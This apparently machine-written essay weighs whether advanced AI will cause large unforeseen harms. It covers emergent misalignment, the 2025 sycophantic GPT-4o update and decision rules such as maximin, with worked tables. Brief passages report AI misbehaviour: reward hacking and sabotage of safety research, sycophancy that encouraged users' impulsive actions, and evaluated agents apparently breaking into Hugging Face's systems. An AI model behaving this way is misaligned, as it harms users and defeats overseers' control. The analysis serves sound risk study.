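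Researchers had not expected this result. Evans says that his team described the experiment in a small survey without revealing the outcome, and the respondents did not predict it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) refers to a pre-registered survey, probably the same one, in which experts failed to predict the result. A small survey can't measure what the whole field believed, but it is better evidence than people's memories of whether they were surprised.

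Other groups have found the effect with different training data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three fine-tuned models on 168 questions outside their training subjects. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, fine-tuned a model on harmless aesthetic preferences.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
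| Insecure code, selected questions | About 20% | Nature Asia |
| Insecure code, larger set of questions | 5.9% | Quanta Magazine |
| Bad medical or financial advice | 40% | Quanta Magazine |
| Medicine, finance and sports, tested separately | 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% | *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* |
| Harmless aesthetic preferences | 5.9% of coherent answers | *Position* |

These percentages aren't directly comparable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that the rate depends on the questions, who or what judges the answers, and how bad an answer must be to count. The result for aesthetic preferences makes the usual explanation less certain, because that training data was not malicious. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the basic effect but found it sensitive to apparently minor features of the data. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to correct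 the models almost immediately, but much of the apparent improvement came from differences in answer length.

The effect is therefore real but hard to measure, and a low rate doesn't guarantee that a model is safe. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that common remedies, such as adding harmless examples to the training data, can leave bad behaviour that appears only in certain contexts. A developer who didn't test the model in those contexts would miss it.

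Evans also describes more realistic cases. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model on coding tasks where it could get full marks by cheating. As it learned to cheat, it developed other bad behaviours, and it tried to sabotage safety research when the researchers used it on real code. Anthropic also found some misalignment in models it had trained to answer even harmful requests. It used these models only internally, but it had not intended the change in their values and did not notice it at first.

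Earlier work had predicted the general type of problem. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a game-playing system to reach a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When they moved the coin, the system often kept running to the right, because it had learned a different goal from the one they intended. *The Waluigi Effect*, a 2023 essay by Cleo Nardo, came closer to predicting the problem by arguing that training a chatbot to have a good character could make the opposite character easier to bring out. Both works gave developers reasons to test models in unfamiliar situations, but neither predicted that training a model on flawed code would lead it to praise Nazis, and Evans knows of no theory that did.

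In a 2025 talk, Soligo and colleagues said that emergent misalignment was not very concerning because it was so obvious. They were more worried about other unexpected effects of training that nobody had found yet.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a short release could affect many of them.

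OpenAI's first explanation was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time (quoted in Willison, 2025). An answer that flatters someone may get a good rating even if it leads them to make a bad decision a week later.

OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave their doubts less weight than the favourable results. None of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy.

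Unlike emergent misalignment, sycophancy was a well-known harm. Researchers at Anthropic had published measurements of it in 2022 and 2023. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for its models had a section on avoiding it. OpenAI had therefore identified the harm and could have measured it before release. As with leaded petrol, people failed to act on what they already knew, though OpenAI corrected the failure far sooner.

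OpenAI reported in August 2026 that in July, AI agents it was evaluating had probably broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Researchers had warned for years that AI might pursue an assigned goal by means nobody had authorised.

### What base rate the record supports

To estimate how often people miss serious harms, a historian would need a representative sample of technologies, including unremarkable ones. They could choose 50 at random from those widely used by 1950, read what people predicted at the time, and record what happened. If five had caused serious harms that nobody predicted, the estimated rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 22%. The well-known cases cannot be used to estimate this rate, since people remember them because something went wrong.

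An assessment of harm also depends on when it is made. In 1970, CFCs would still have been judged harmless. Chatbots have been in wide use only since late 2022, less than a tenth of the time it took to discover the danger of CFCs. People noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because it was visible in ordinary conversations. Harms that build up slowly may not have appeared yet, so the early record may make AI's problems look easier to detect than they are.

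The case of CFCs is enough to show that a technology can pass sensible safety checks and still cause serious, worldwide harm of a kind nobody had thought to check for. Leaded petrol and GPT-4o show that a harm can still happen after people have identified it as a risk. People also often seem to anticipate a broad type of harm but miss its form or size, as with the effects of lead on children without symptoms. A planner should therefore put some effort into looking for new kinds of harm and some into measuring familiar ones better.

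This record is not enough to estimate how likely AGI or ASI is to cause a catastrophe. No earlier technology could do most human cognitive work, and if one had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it. The cases also do not show that unforeseen harms usually outweigh unforeseen benefits. Even a false alarm can bring unforeseen benefits. After the swine flu programme, for instance, the United States had a national system for monitoring disease. The claim that advanced AI will almost certainly bring some large, unidentified harm therefore needs further argument.

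## The argument that large unidentified harms are nearly inevitable

The case for expecting large unidentified harms from advanced AI starts from the historical record and adds reasons why AI might surprise people more than earlier technologies did. It has five premises:

1. Advanced AI will reach almost every human activity.
2. Many harms come from interactions between AI systems, people and institutions, and nobody can model all of these interactions together.
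3. Comparable technologies brought large harms that nobody had predicted.
4. People defend themselves against the harms they have named, so a disproportionate share of the harms that strike are ones they have not named.
5. A system that finds options humans cannot conceive of will also make possible harms that humans cannot conceive of.

If all this is true, the argument goes, advanced AI will almost certainly cause at least one large harm that nobody described in advance. Different writers defend different parts of the argument, and some parts are much stronger than others.

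### How well the premises hold up

AGI could reach almost every activity, because nearly every job includes some cognitive work. How quickly it would spread is less certain. If AI spread over decades, people might notice a problem in one industry before it appeared in the next.

The best-known work on harmful interactions is by the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. His book *Normal Accidents* explains that four things went wrong together. Three of them had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four alone. In combination, they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and more than half of the reactor core melted.

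Perrow concluded that such accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and "tightly coupled". The parts of a complex system affect one another in ways the designers did not plan. A tightly coupled system has so little slack that one failure quickly causes the next. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can step in for an absent one. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can understand a failure even if they can't stop it. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, and so might be an economy in which AI systems trade with one another at high speed.

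*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI regulation. Many rules sort AI systems by risk, but a low-risk model can become dangerous when a company builds it into a longer chain of decisions. Companies can also redesign their products to stay just below a regulatory threshold, which moves the harm somewhere regulators aren't looking. The argument is theoretical, but it explains how a planner could assess every system separately and still miss a harm.

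Perrow, however, uses "inevitable" to mean that an accident will happen eventually, perhaps very rarely. He also thinks catastrophes are hard to produce. Hundreds of chemical plants could have caused a disaster like the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed 4,000 to 10,000 people, but only the Bhopal plant did. The US government counted 17 American releases in 20 years that had the same potential. None became a catastrophe, because other conditions were missing, such as a large, unwarned population nearby. Seventeen cases are too few to be very reassuring, since even if each release had a 16% chance of becoming a catastrophe, there would be a 5% chance that none did.

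Perrow doesn't count Bhopal, Chernobyl or the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as accidents of the Three Mile Island type, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes. His theory is therefore a better reason to expect surprises than to expect disasters. Safety researchers also dispute the theory. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* proposes a different approach to safety, meant to avoid the theory's limitations.

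CFCs fit the premise about earlier technologies, but the historical record is too selective to show how often such surprises happen. The physicist Michael Nielsen, who is deeply worried about superintelligence, accepts in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that for each case like asbestos or leaded petrol, there are thousands of innovations whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame.

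Public warnings can prevent the harms they describe. The sociologist Robert Merton made a related point in a 1936 paper on unanticipated consequences. *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) lists the causes he identified, which include ignorance, error and public predictions. One of Merton's examples was Karl Marx's prediction that workers would become poorer, which encouraged them to organise and so helped stop it from coming true.

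Better defences against named harms make unnamed harms a larger share of those that happen. Suppose that 100 harms each have a 10% chance of happening, and that people have named 80 of them and found defences that stop nine out of ten of those. On average, 0.8 named harms and 2 unnamed ones will happen, so 71% of the harms that happen will be unnamed, compared with 20% of the original list. If the defences stop only half of the named harms, 4 named and 2 unnamed ones will happen, and the unnamed share falls to 33%. Leaded petrol and the flattering version of GPT-4o suggest that defences against named harms are often poor.

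The same number of unnamed harms happen in both versions of the example, though. Defending against named harms makes unnamed ones a larger share of what goes wrong, but it doesn't make them more likely unless the defences themselves cause harm. This premise is a reason to look for unnamed harms, but it gives almost no support to the claim that one is nearly inevitable.

The last premise is the one most specific to AI. It needs care because people can often foresee a result without foreseeing how it will come about. A beginner at chess cannot predict a grandmaster's moves but can confidently predict losing. Similarly, a planner can write "a new weapon kills millions" without knowing how the weapon would work. Whether the planner has identified the harm depends on the standard. If identifying a harm requires telling people what to measure, the planner has not done so, and an ASI could easily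 cause unidentified harms. By a looser standard, someone would already have listed most of the harms an ASI would cause.

### What Nielsen claims

Nielsen has written several essays on the dangers that scientific knowledge can uncover. He uses "ASI" to mean a system that can quickly learn to do nearly all intellectual tasks far better than an intelligent human, which is a weaker requirement than outperforming large groups of experts.

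One example in *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) is Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb tested in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons but got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that lithium-7, one form of lithium in the bomb, would not contribute. More than a thousand people suffered serious exposure to radiation. Eight years earlier, physicists had investigated whether a hydrogen bomb could set the atmosphere on fire and had correctly concluded that it could not, but the harm came from the unrelated mistake about lithium-7. The designers did know that they were testing a dangerous weapon, however, so the size of the harm was more of a surprise than its kind.

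*Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023) argues that any deep understanding of nature can be used for both good and harm, and calls such dual uses "very near inevitable". Quantum mechanics, for example, contributed to computer chips, modern medicine and nuclear weapons. Nielsen's claim is weaker than the claim that large unidentified harms are nearly inevitable, because people may foresee a harmful use or may never put it into practice.

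Nielsen comes closer to the full argument elsewhere. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he writes that people should "expect to fail to anticipate" what an ASI could do, since it will see possibilities they do not. In the 2026 essay, he predicts that science will uncover many unsuspected threats if ASI greatly speeds it up, but leaves the case for such a speed-up to another occasion.

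Nielsen worries most that an ASI might discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple way for a small group to cause a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" raises the same possibility. Nobody knows of such a recipe today. Whether one exists depends on the laws of physics and on people's defences, and Nielsen treats this as a separate question from whether an ASI could find it.

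Nielsen gives reasons to take seriously the possibility that a recipe for ruin exists. About 2.4 billion years ago, some bacteria evolved a new way to live on sunlight that released oxygen as waste, which probably poisoned much of the other life on Earth. The atomic bomb would have sounded absurd to anyone who did not know nuclear physics, and Admiral William Leahy, an expert on explosives, told President Truman that it would never go off. These examples show that small causes can have enormous effects and that experts can fail to foresee them, but they do not prove that a recipe for ruin exists. Nielsen thinks an ASI is very likely to find one. He admits that this is partly an intuition, and suspects that physicists and chemists share it more often than economists do.

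### The chance of at least one surprise

Suppose that AI affects 50 separate areas of life, such as banking, farming and schooling, and has a 5% chance of causing a large surprise in each. If the areas are independent, the chance of at least one surprise is:

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

*p* is the chance for each area and *n* is the number of areas. Many small chances can add up to near certainty, but the 50 areas and the 5% chance are both invented. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

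| Assumption about the 50 areas | Chance of at least one large surprise |
|---|---|
| Independent, 5% each | 92% |
| Independent, 1% each | 39% |
| Independent, 0.1% each | 5% |
| Equal odds that the chance is 1% in every area or 9% in every area | 69% |
| A 10% chance that every area faces a 50% risk, and otherwise no risk | 10% |
| All the areas are hit together or not at all, with a 5% chance | 5% |

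How plausible the first three rows are depends on what "large" means. A 5% chance for each area may be too low if it means a billion dollars of damage, and even 0.1% may be too high if it means millions of deaths. Someone who reaches 92% by counting billion-dollar harms can't then treat the result as a 92% chance of millions of deaths.

In the last three rows, the average risk for each area is still 5%, but unforeseen harms tend to occur in many areas together. This is realistic, because banks, farms and schools might all use the same few AI models. Correlation raises the chance that no area is harmed, but also the chance that many are harmed at once. In the fifth row, there is a 10% chance that about 25 areas are harmed. If the areas were independent, the chance of even ten unforeseen harms would be below 1 in 1,000. Widespread failures are harder to repair, because fewer unaffected areas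 can help.

The answer can also depend on how people draw the boundaries between areas. If they split every area in two and kept the 5% figure for each half, the chance of a surprise would rise from 92% to 99%, although nothing in the world had changed. To be consistent, they would have to lower the figure for each half to about 2.5%.

### Three different conclusions

The 92% is an estimate of the chance that some large unidentified harm occurs. Further evidence is needed to conclude that AI will cause an irreversible harm or that its harms will outweigh its benefits, though people sometimes draw these conclusions from the 92% figure.

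Every death is irreversible, so the claim about irreversible harm has to concern damage that a whole society cannot repair. If one large surprise in 20 is irreversible in this sense, the chance for each area falls from 5% to 0.25%, and the chance of at least one across 50 independent areas is 12%. If only one in 100 is, the chance across all 50 areas is 2.5%. Irreversible harm is therefore not nearly inevitable at these rates, though both chances would be alarming if the harm were human extinction.

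To conclude that the harms outweigh the benefits, people also need to know how bad the surprises would be. Suppose that AI's benefits are worth 100 units and that it causes 2.5 large surprises on average, as 50 areas with a 5% chance each would imply. If each surprise does 4 units of harm, the expected harm is 10 units, far less than the benefits. Now suppose that a few surprises are disasters that do 10,000 units of harm each. If one surprise in 1,000 is a disaster, the expected harm is 35 units. If one in 100 is, it is 260. The expected harm exceeds the benefits if more than about one surprise in 280 is a disaster, and nobody has data that could distinguish one in 100 from one in 1,000 for disasters that have never happened.

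### Reasoning about possibilities nobody has thought of

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford describes a similar problem in science. Scientists often choose a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if they have thought of the right theory. Stanford argues that they have repeatedly failed to think of it, even when the evidence they had would have supported it. Darwin, for example, thought that particles from all over the body collected in eggs and sperm. He seems not to have considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material. Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably missing serious alternatives too.

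The same reasoning applies to a developer who rules out every harm on a list and declares a system safe. Critics of Stanford reply that science now has far more researchers and better methods, so past failures may be a poor guide. AI safety has grown too, but it is young, and its researchers are trying to anticipate systems that don't exist yet. Stanford's argument therefore gives good reason to think that lists of harms are incomplete, but it doesn't show that the missing harms are large.

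A catch-all entry for unlisted harms gives a planner no guidance on how to learn from experience. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 50% chance that a widely used AI system is causing a large harm nobody has identified, and five years pass without anyone noticing anything wrong. To update this estimate with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, the planner needs to estimate how likely it is that a real harm would have gone unnoticed for that long. If such harms usually show up quickly, as GPT-4o's flattery did, that probability might be 10%, and the planner's estimate should fall to 9%. If they take decades to show up, as the damage from CFCs did, it might be 95%, and the estimate should fall only to 49%. The planner cannot choose between these figures without knowing something about the harm, and the catch-all entry contains no such information.

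In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that people can be aware of their own unawareness, for instance because they have been surprised before. But they also explain that learning of a new possibility can change how likely the old ones seem relative to one another. Setting aside some probability for the catch-all can therefore be inadequate, because unidentified harms can also make the estimates for named harms wrong. Suppose a planner thinks misuse is twice as likely as malfunction, and then hears about emergent misalignment, where training a model on one bad habit makes it behave badly in general. Malfunction should now seem more likely relative to misuse.

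Hilary Greaves's paper *Cluelessness* (2016) helps to explain when unknown effects can be ignored. Helping someone across a road could change later events in countless ways, but there is no more reason to expect a distant disaster from helping than from walking past, so these possibilities cancel out. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, people have reasons to expect both good and bad effects but cannot tell which reasons are stronger. Faster AI development is a complex case because rapid discovery could bring cures that nobody has imagined but also give institutions less time to catch unfamiliar dangers.

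Anthony DiGiovanni argues in a 2025 series of essays that unawareness makes this problem much worse for anyone who wants to do the most good overall. If people can describe possible outcomes only vaguely and incompletely, he thinks they are not justified in assigning a single number to an option's expected value. Suppose that faster development has known net benefits of 100 units, but its unidentified effects could reasonably be worth anything from −300 to +200. The total then ranges from −200 to +300, so we can't tell from the calculation whether going faster is better. A critic could reply that people still have to act and that a rough best guess is better than none, but such a guess would be a weak basis for saying that the harms outweigh the benefits, or the reverse.

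### Objections and replies

The main objections affect the three conclusions differently.

| Objection | Some large unidentified harm | An irreversible one | Harms that outweigh the benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unidentified benefits may cancel the harms | Survives | Survives | Does not survive without further evidence |
| The argument condemns every technology | Survives | Needs reasons specific to AI | Does not survive without further evidence |
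| The argument cannot be refuted | Survives if people set a date and a threshold | Only partly testable | Hardly testable |
| The argument guides no action | Survives | Survives | Unaffected |
| AI will help to find and repair harms | Survives | Weakened | Weakened |
| AI is a normal technology | Survives | Much weaker | Much weaker |

#### Unidentified benefits may cancel the harms

Merton warned against assuming that unanticipated consequences are bad, and basic science has brought many benefits that nobody was looking for. Nielsen agrees that there is no reason in principle to expect knowledge to have more bad uses than good ones, and considers whether it does an empirical question.

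People who worry about harms can give three reasons to doubt that unknown benefits and harms cancel exactly, though these reasons don't show which are larger. Companies search hard for benefits because they can sell them, so lists of benefits may be more complete than lists of harms. People also usually have to build and adopt something to get a benefit, whereas a pollutant or a virus can spread without anyone's consent. And a later benefit cannot make up for extinction, because nobody would be left to enjoy it. Even if benefits and harms did cancel, an unexpected cure would not prevent an unexpected harm from happening, so the objection does not affect the other two conclusions.

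#### The argument condemns every technology

Most of the argument's premises would have applied to electricity in 1882, when Thomas Edison opened a coal-fired power station in New York. Someone who predicted then that electricity would cause a large unidentified harm would have been right, because coal-fired power stations became a major cause of global warming. Yet hardly anyone thinks people should have rejected electricity. A technology can therefore bring a large unidentified harm and still be well worth having.

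Nielsen describes a more hopeful pattern over the past four centuries, in which technology has made individuals much more powerful but violence between people has declined and life has generally become safer. Laws, institutions and cooperation improved faster than the dangers grew. Anyone who argues that AI will break this pattern has to explain what makes it different. Nielsen thinks the difference is speed, and he would leave the dangers of technology to future generations if he did not expect ASI to accelerate them. The case for an irreversible harm therefore depends heavily on whether that acceleration happens.

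#### The argument cannot be refuted

If no large unidentified harm has appeared by 2040, a defender of the argument can still say that one is coming. Forecasters could make the claim testable by fixing its terms in advance. For example, they could predict that by 2040 AI will have caused a harm that killed at least 100,000 people or cost at least $1 trillion, and that no entry in today's AI Risk Repository described that harm specifically enough for people to know what to measure. Independent judges could then decide whether the forecast was right.

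Claims about irreversible harms are harder to test. Decades may pass before anyone knows whether damage is permanent, and after an extinction no one would be left to judge. Nielsen describes three further obstacles. A detailed and convincing route to catastrophe could help someone follow it. A convincing warning could lead people to prevent the disaster, which would make the warning look mistaken. And if humans can describe a route in detail, finding it does not require superhuman intelligence. He points out that these obstacles make it hard to argue well on either side, so the lack of a detailed story is not evidence for the danger. Testing whether the harms outweighed the benefits would be even harder, because it would require knowing what the world would have been like without AI.

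#### The argument guides no action

A government cannot work out which law to pass just from knowing that something unexpected will go wrong. Slowing AI down could also have unidentified harms, so the argument does not automatically favour caution. These are objections to the argument's usefulness and do not make its conclusions less likely to be true.

People can still prepare for harms they cannot identify. Perrow recommends redesigning dangerous systems so that their parts interact less and failures are less likely to spread, or abandoning the systems if the possible catastrophe is too great. Air traffic controllers did something similar by introducing separation rules and narrow routes. Nielsen gives the example of fire, for which people developed better materials, building codes and alarms rather than trying to invent a match that could never start a dangerous fire. These measures help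 whatever the cause of a fire.

#### AI will help to find and repair harms

The same systems that create new dangers could monitor the environment, search for side effects and design remedies. In the 2025 essay, Nielsen imagines someone asking an ASI to design a deadly virus. He says the best sceptical response is that institutions, helped by ASI, will control the danger in other ways.

But technology may speed up more than defences do. Suppose AI makes new products spread ten times as fast and lets people discover their harms in half the time. Five times as much exposure would then build up before anyone notices the harms. Nielsen argues that defences often require whole societies to coordinate, and that this coordination moves only as fast as institutions do. Some evidence also takes time to appear, however intelligent the observer. Some drugs' side effects, for example, emerge only after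 years.

Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that safety measures also add complexity and can lead to new kinds of accident. One of the four failures at Three Mile Island involved a newly installed safety device, and a test of a new safety system helped cause the Chernobyl disaster. Even so, AI could let people repair many harms that would otherwise have been permanent. How many depends on whether people still control the AI systems and have enough time to use them.

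#### AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest case for adaptation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that people can keep control of AI and that its main effects will probably unfold over decades. They still consider it important, comparing it with electricity and the internet. After a better model is invented, companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Each step takes time, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor note that much of the software behind high-stakes decisions about individuals still uses decades-old statistical methods.

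If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI is a normal technology, people will usually see smaller failures before larger ones and have time to respond. This would make an irreversible surprise much less likely and reduce the chance of many failures at once. They still worry that a normal technology could increase inequality, concentrate power and damage democracy, and they recall the terrible conditions that many workers endured during the industrial revolution. They recommend making society resilient enough to absorb shocks nobody predicted.

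Slow adoption protects less against harms that start inside an AI laboratory. OpenAI was still evaluating the agents that apparently broke into Hugging Face, so that harm did not depend on ordinary businesses adopting the technology. Automated AI research could also happen mostly within a few companies. Even where AI does spread slowly, people can adapt only to harms they notice, and it took decades to notice the harm from CFCs.

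## Choosing a decision rule when some harms are unknown

Governments and developers have to choose how fast to advance AI before anyone knows whether it will cause a large unidentified harm. A decision rule is a method for choosing among plans based on their possible outcomes. Five common rules are expected value, maximin, minimax regret, the precautionary principle and robust satisficing. Two people who agree on every fact about AI can still choose different plans because they use different rules.

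### Three plans and three states of the world

Decision theorists usually set out a choice as a table of plans and "states", the ways the world might turn out. The numbers in this table are invented. The payoffs are benefits minus harms in arbitrary units, and *c* is the unknown probability of an irreversible surprise.

| Plan | No large surprise | Repairable surprise | Irreversible surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
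| Fast development | 100 | 40 | −1,000 |
| Paced development | 80 | 60 | −400 |
| Long pause | 20 | 15 | −50 |
| *Probability* | 0.7 − *c* | 0.3 | *c* |

A surprise here means a large unidentified harm. If the surprise is repairable, paced development does better than fast development because fewer people depend on the technology when somebody notices the problem. The long pause brings some benefit because people can keep using the AI they already have, but it can still end badly because those systems may have hidden dangers too.

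The probabilities are the same for all three plans. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, gives this as an example of how decision theorists expect people to set up a table, with states that do not depend on the plan. A planner who thinks slower development makes disaster less likely can give the slower plan a smaller loss in the last column.

Helgeson also points out that the standard rules all assume a table that already lists every relevant possibility. The two surprise columns complete the table only as catch-all entries. Nobody can calculate the damage from a harm that nobody has described, so the −1,000 is as much a guess as *c*.

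### Expected value

For fast development, the expected value is:

100(0.7 − *c*) + 40(0.3) − 1,000*c* = 82 − 1,100*c*

The same calculation gives 74 − 480*c* for paced development and 18.5 − 70*c* for the long pause. Fast development is therefore best if *c* is below about 1.3%, paced development if *c* is between there and 13.5%, and the long pause if *c* is higher.

| *c* | Fast | Paced | Pause |
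|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80.9 | 73.5 | 18.4 |
| 1% | 71.0 | 69.2 | 17.8 |
| 5% | 27.0 | 50.0 | 15.0 |
| 10% | −28.0 | 26.0 | 11.5 |
| 20% | −138.0 | −22.0 | 4.5 |

Choosing the option with the highest expected value takes every payoff and probability into account and gives the best average result over many separate decisions. The philosopher John Broome recommends this rule for climate policy even when the evidence doesn't settle the probabilities. According to *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), his advice is to "do your best with probabilities and values" and then choose the plan with the highest expected value.

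The choice depends on *c*, the hardest number in the table to estimate. For example, Toby Ord's range for catastrophe from unforeseen man-made risks is 1.1% to 10%, so a planner who used it for *c* could not tell whether fast or paced development was better.

Underestimating *c* can also do much more harm than overestimating it. A planner whose best guess is 1% would choose fast development for an expected gain of 1.8 units over paced development. If *c* is really 10%, that choice loses 54 units. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, the main worry about relying on a best guess is that the plan that looks best may be catastrophic under other probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. The argument about long-run averages is weak here because people may not get a second try after an irreversible harm.

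### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin needs no probabilities. The planner finds the worst payoff of each plan and picks the plan whose worst payoff is least bad. The worst payoffs are −1,000, −400 and −50, so the planner chooses the long pause.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that maximin is reasonable when people have no reliable probabilities, when some outcomes are unacceptable, and when they care little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees. Decisions about AI may well meet the first two conditions. The third is harder to satisfy, because a patient who will die without a new treatment cares a great deal about the extra gains.

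The economist John Harsanyi objected that a person who followed maximin would turn down an excellent job in another city because the plane there might crash. Under maximin, the planner in the table would choose the pause even if *c* were one in a billion. The planner would also choose the pause if its worst payoff were −399 instead of −50, giving up 60 units in one state and 45 in another to save one unit in the third.

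Minimax regret gives more weight to missed benefits. Regret is the difference between a plan's payoff and the best payoff available in the same state. The planner picks the plan with the smallest maximum regret.

| Plan | No large surprise | Repairable surprise | Irreversible surprise | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast development | 0 | 20 | 950 | 950 |
| Paced development | 20 | 0 | 350 | 350 |
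| Long pause | 80 | 45 | 0 | 80 |

The planner again chooses the pause, but this time the 80 units of lost benefits count against it.

A well-known objection to minimax regret is that an option nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose someone proposes an all-out race whose outcomes are valued at 500, 40 and −5,000. Its largest regret is 4,950, so the planner rejects it. But adding the race to the options raises the regret of every other plan if there is no surprise, to 480 for the pause and 420 for paced development. The planner then switches from the pause to paced development, although neither plan has changed.

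### The precautionary principle

In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments adopted a weak version of the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Strong versions require anyone who wants to introduce a technology to show first that it is safe.

Companies sold leaded petrol for decades on the grounds that nobody had proved any harm to the public, which is a good argument for the weak version of the principle. In the table, the weak version allows a planner to choose paced development without proof that *c* is above zero. This choice lowers expected value by 8 units if *c* is almost zero, and it reduces the loss from an irreversible surprise by 600. But the planner still has to use another rule alongside the principle to decide whether that trade-off is "cost-effective".

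A planner who followed the strong version would reject both fast and paced development, since nobody can show that either is free of irreversible harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions also forbid the alternatives. Precautions can do harm, as the 1976 swine flu vaccinations did. The pause can end in a loss of 50 units, so the planner would have to reject it too. Defenders of the strong version can answer that the burden of proof should fall only on new activities, but then they must explain why deaths from a delayed cure matter less than deaths from a new technology.

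### Robust satisficing

A planner who cannot settle on one value for *c* may still be able to give a range, say from 0.1% to 20%. Philosophers have proposed several rules for such cases. One permits any plan that is best for some value in the range, which here means all three. Another picks the plan whose lowest expected value is highest, which favours the pause. A third averages each plan's highest and lowest expected values and picks the plan with the highest average, which favours paced development. Mogensen and Thorstad object that the last two rules give the extremes too much influence, since a plan gets no credit for doing well in the middle of the range.

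Robust satisficing is an alternative mainly from engineers and policy analysts, including researchers at RAND. "Satisficing" means looking for a good enough result instead of the best possible one. The planner sets a minimum standard and prefers the plan that meets it under the widest range of conditions. Its supporters still recommend expected value where people know the probabilities well.

Suppose an expected value of 30 is good enough. Fast development meets this standard if *c* is at most 4.7%, and paced development meets it if *c* is at most 9.2%. The pause never meets it, because its expected value is at most 18.5. The planner therefore chooses paced development. A different standard can change the choice.

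| Minimum acceptable expected value | Fast is acceptable up to | Paced is acceptable up to | Pause is acceptable up to | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5% | 15.4% | 26.4% | Pause |
| 15 | 6.1% | 12.3% | 5.0% | Paced |
| 30 | 4.7% | 9.2% | Never | Paced |
| 60 | 2.0% | 2.9% | Never | Paced |
| 75 | 0.6% | Never | Never | Fast |

Paced development wins for any standard between about 9 and 68, so the planner doesn't need to set the standard precisely.

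Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that approval voting may help justify the rule. In approval voting, people vote for every candidate they find acceptable, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Here, each plausible value of *c* corresponds to a voter. But somebody has to decide how many voters there are at each value. On an ordinary scale from 0.1% to 20%, paced development is acceptable over 46% of the range and fast development over 23%. On a scale where each tenfold increase takes up the same space, the figures are 85% and 73%. Measuring the width of a range therefore seems to bring back the probabilities the planner was trying to avoid.

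Mogensen and Thorstad think this problem may have an answer in general. With a standard of 30, the problem doesn't arise when comparing fast and paced development, because paced development is acceptable at every value of *c* where fast development is.

Another objection is that the rule ignores how far a plan exceeds the acceptable standard. If *c* is actually 0.1%, choosing paced development gives up about 7 units with no benefit in return. If *c* is above 9.2%, no plan reaches 30, so the planner has to lower the standard or design a better plan. Computer-aided robustness tests can help with that design.

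There is also little evidence about how well the rule works over long periods, because the methods are only a few decades old. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore think its appeal has to rest on intuitions about what makes a choice reasonable. They mention the argument that plans that do well across all known possibilities may also be more likely to avoid catastrophes nobody has thought of, but they are not sure they accept it. CFCs are a counterexample, since they did very well against the two dangers their developers knew about but damaged the ozone layer.

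### How one payoff can change the choice

The two rules that need no probabilities favoured the pause mainly because its worst payoff was only −50. That figure could easily be wrong. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to secret military programmes or less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends.

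Suppose these dangers lower the pause's payoff in the last column from −50 to −450 and leave the other eight payoffs unchanged. Paced development then has the best worst case, and its largest regret is 20, compared with 80 for the pause. It also has a higher expected value than the pause at every possible *c*. A planner who had recommended a pause under maximin would have to drop that recommendation after changing a single guess about how well the pause would work.

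The size of the loss from fast development matters just as much. If it is −500 instead of −1,000, fast development has the highest expected value up to a *c* of 6.7%. If it is −10,000, the limit is 0.08%.

But the planner may not need an exact value for *c*. Helgeson describes a study of Boston's water supply that began with the level of reliability the city wanted and worked backwards to the climates in which the reservoirs would fall short. Scientists then only had to judge how likely those climates were. Similarly, experts who cannot estimate *c* might still agree on whether it is above or below 13.5%.

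### Jones on growth and extinction

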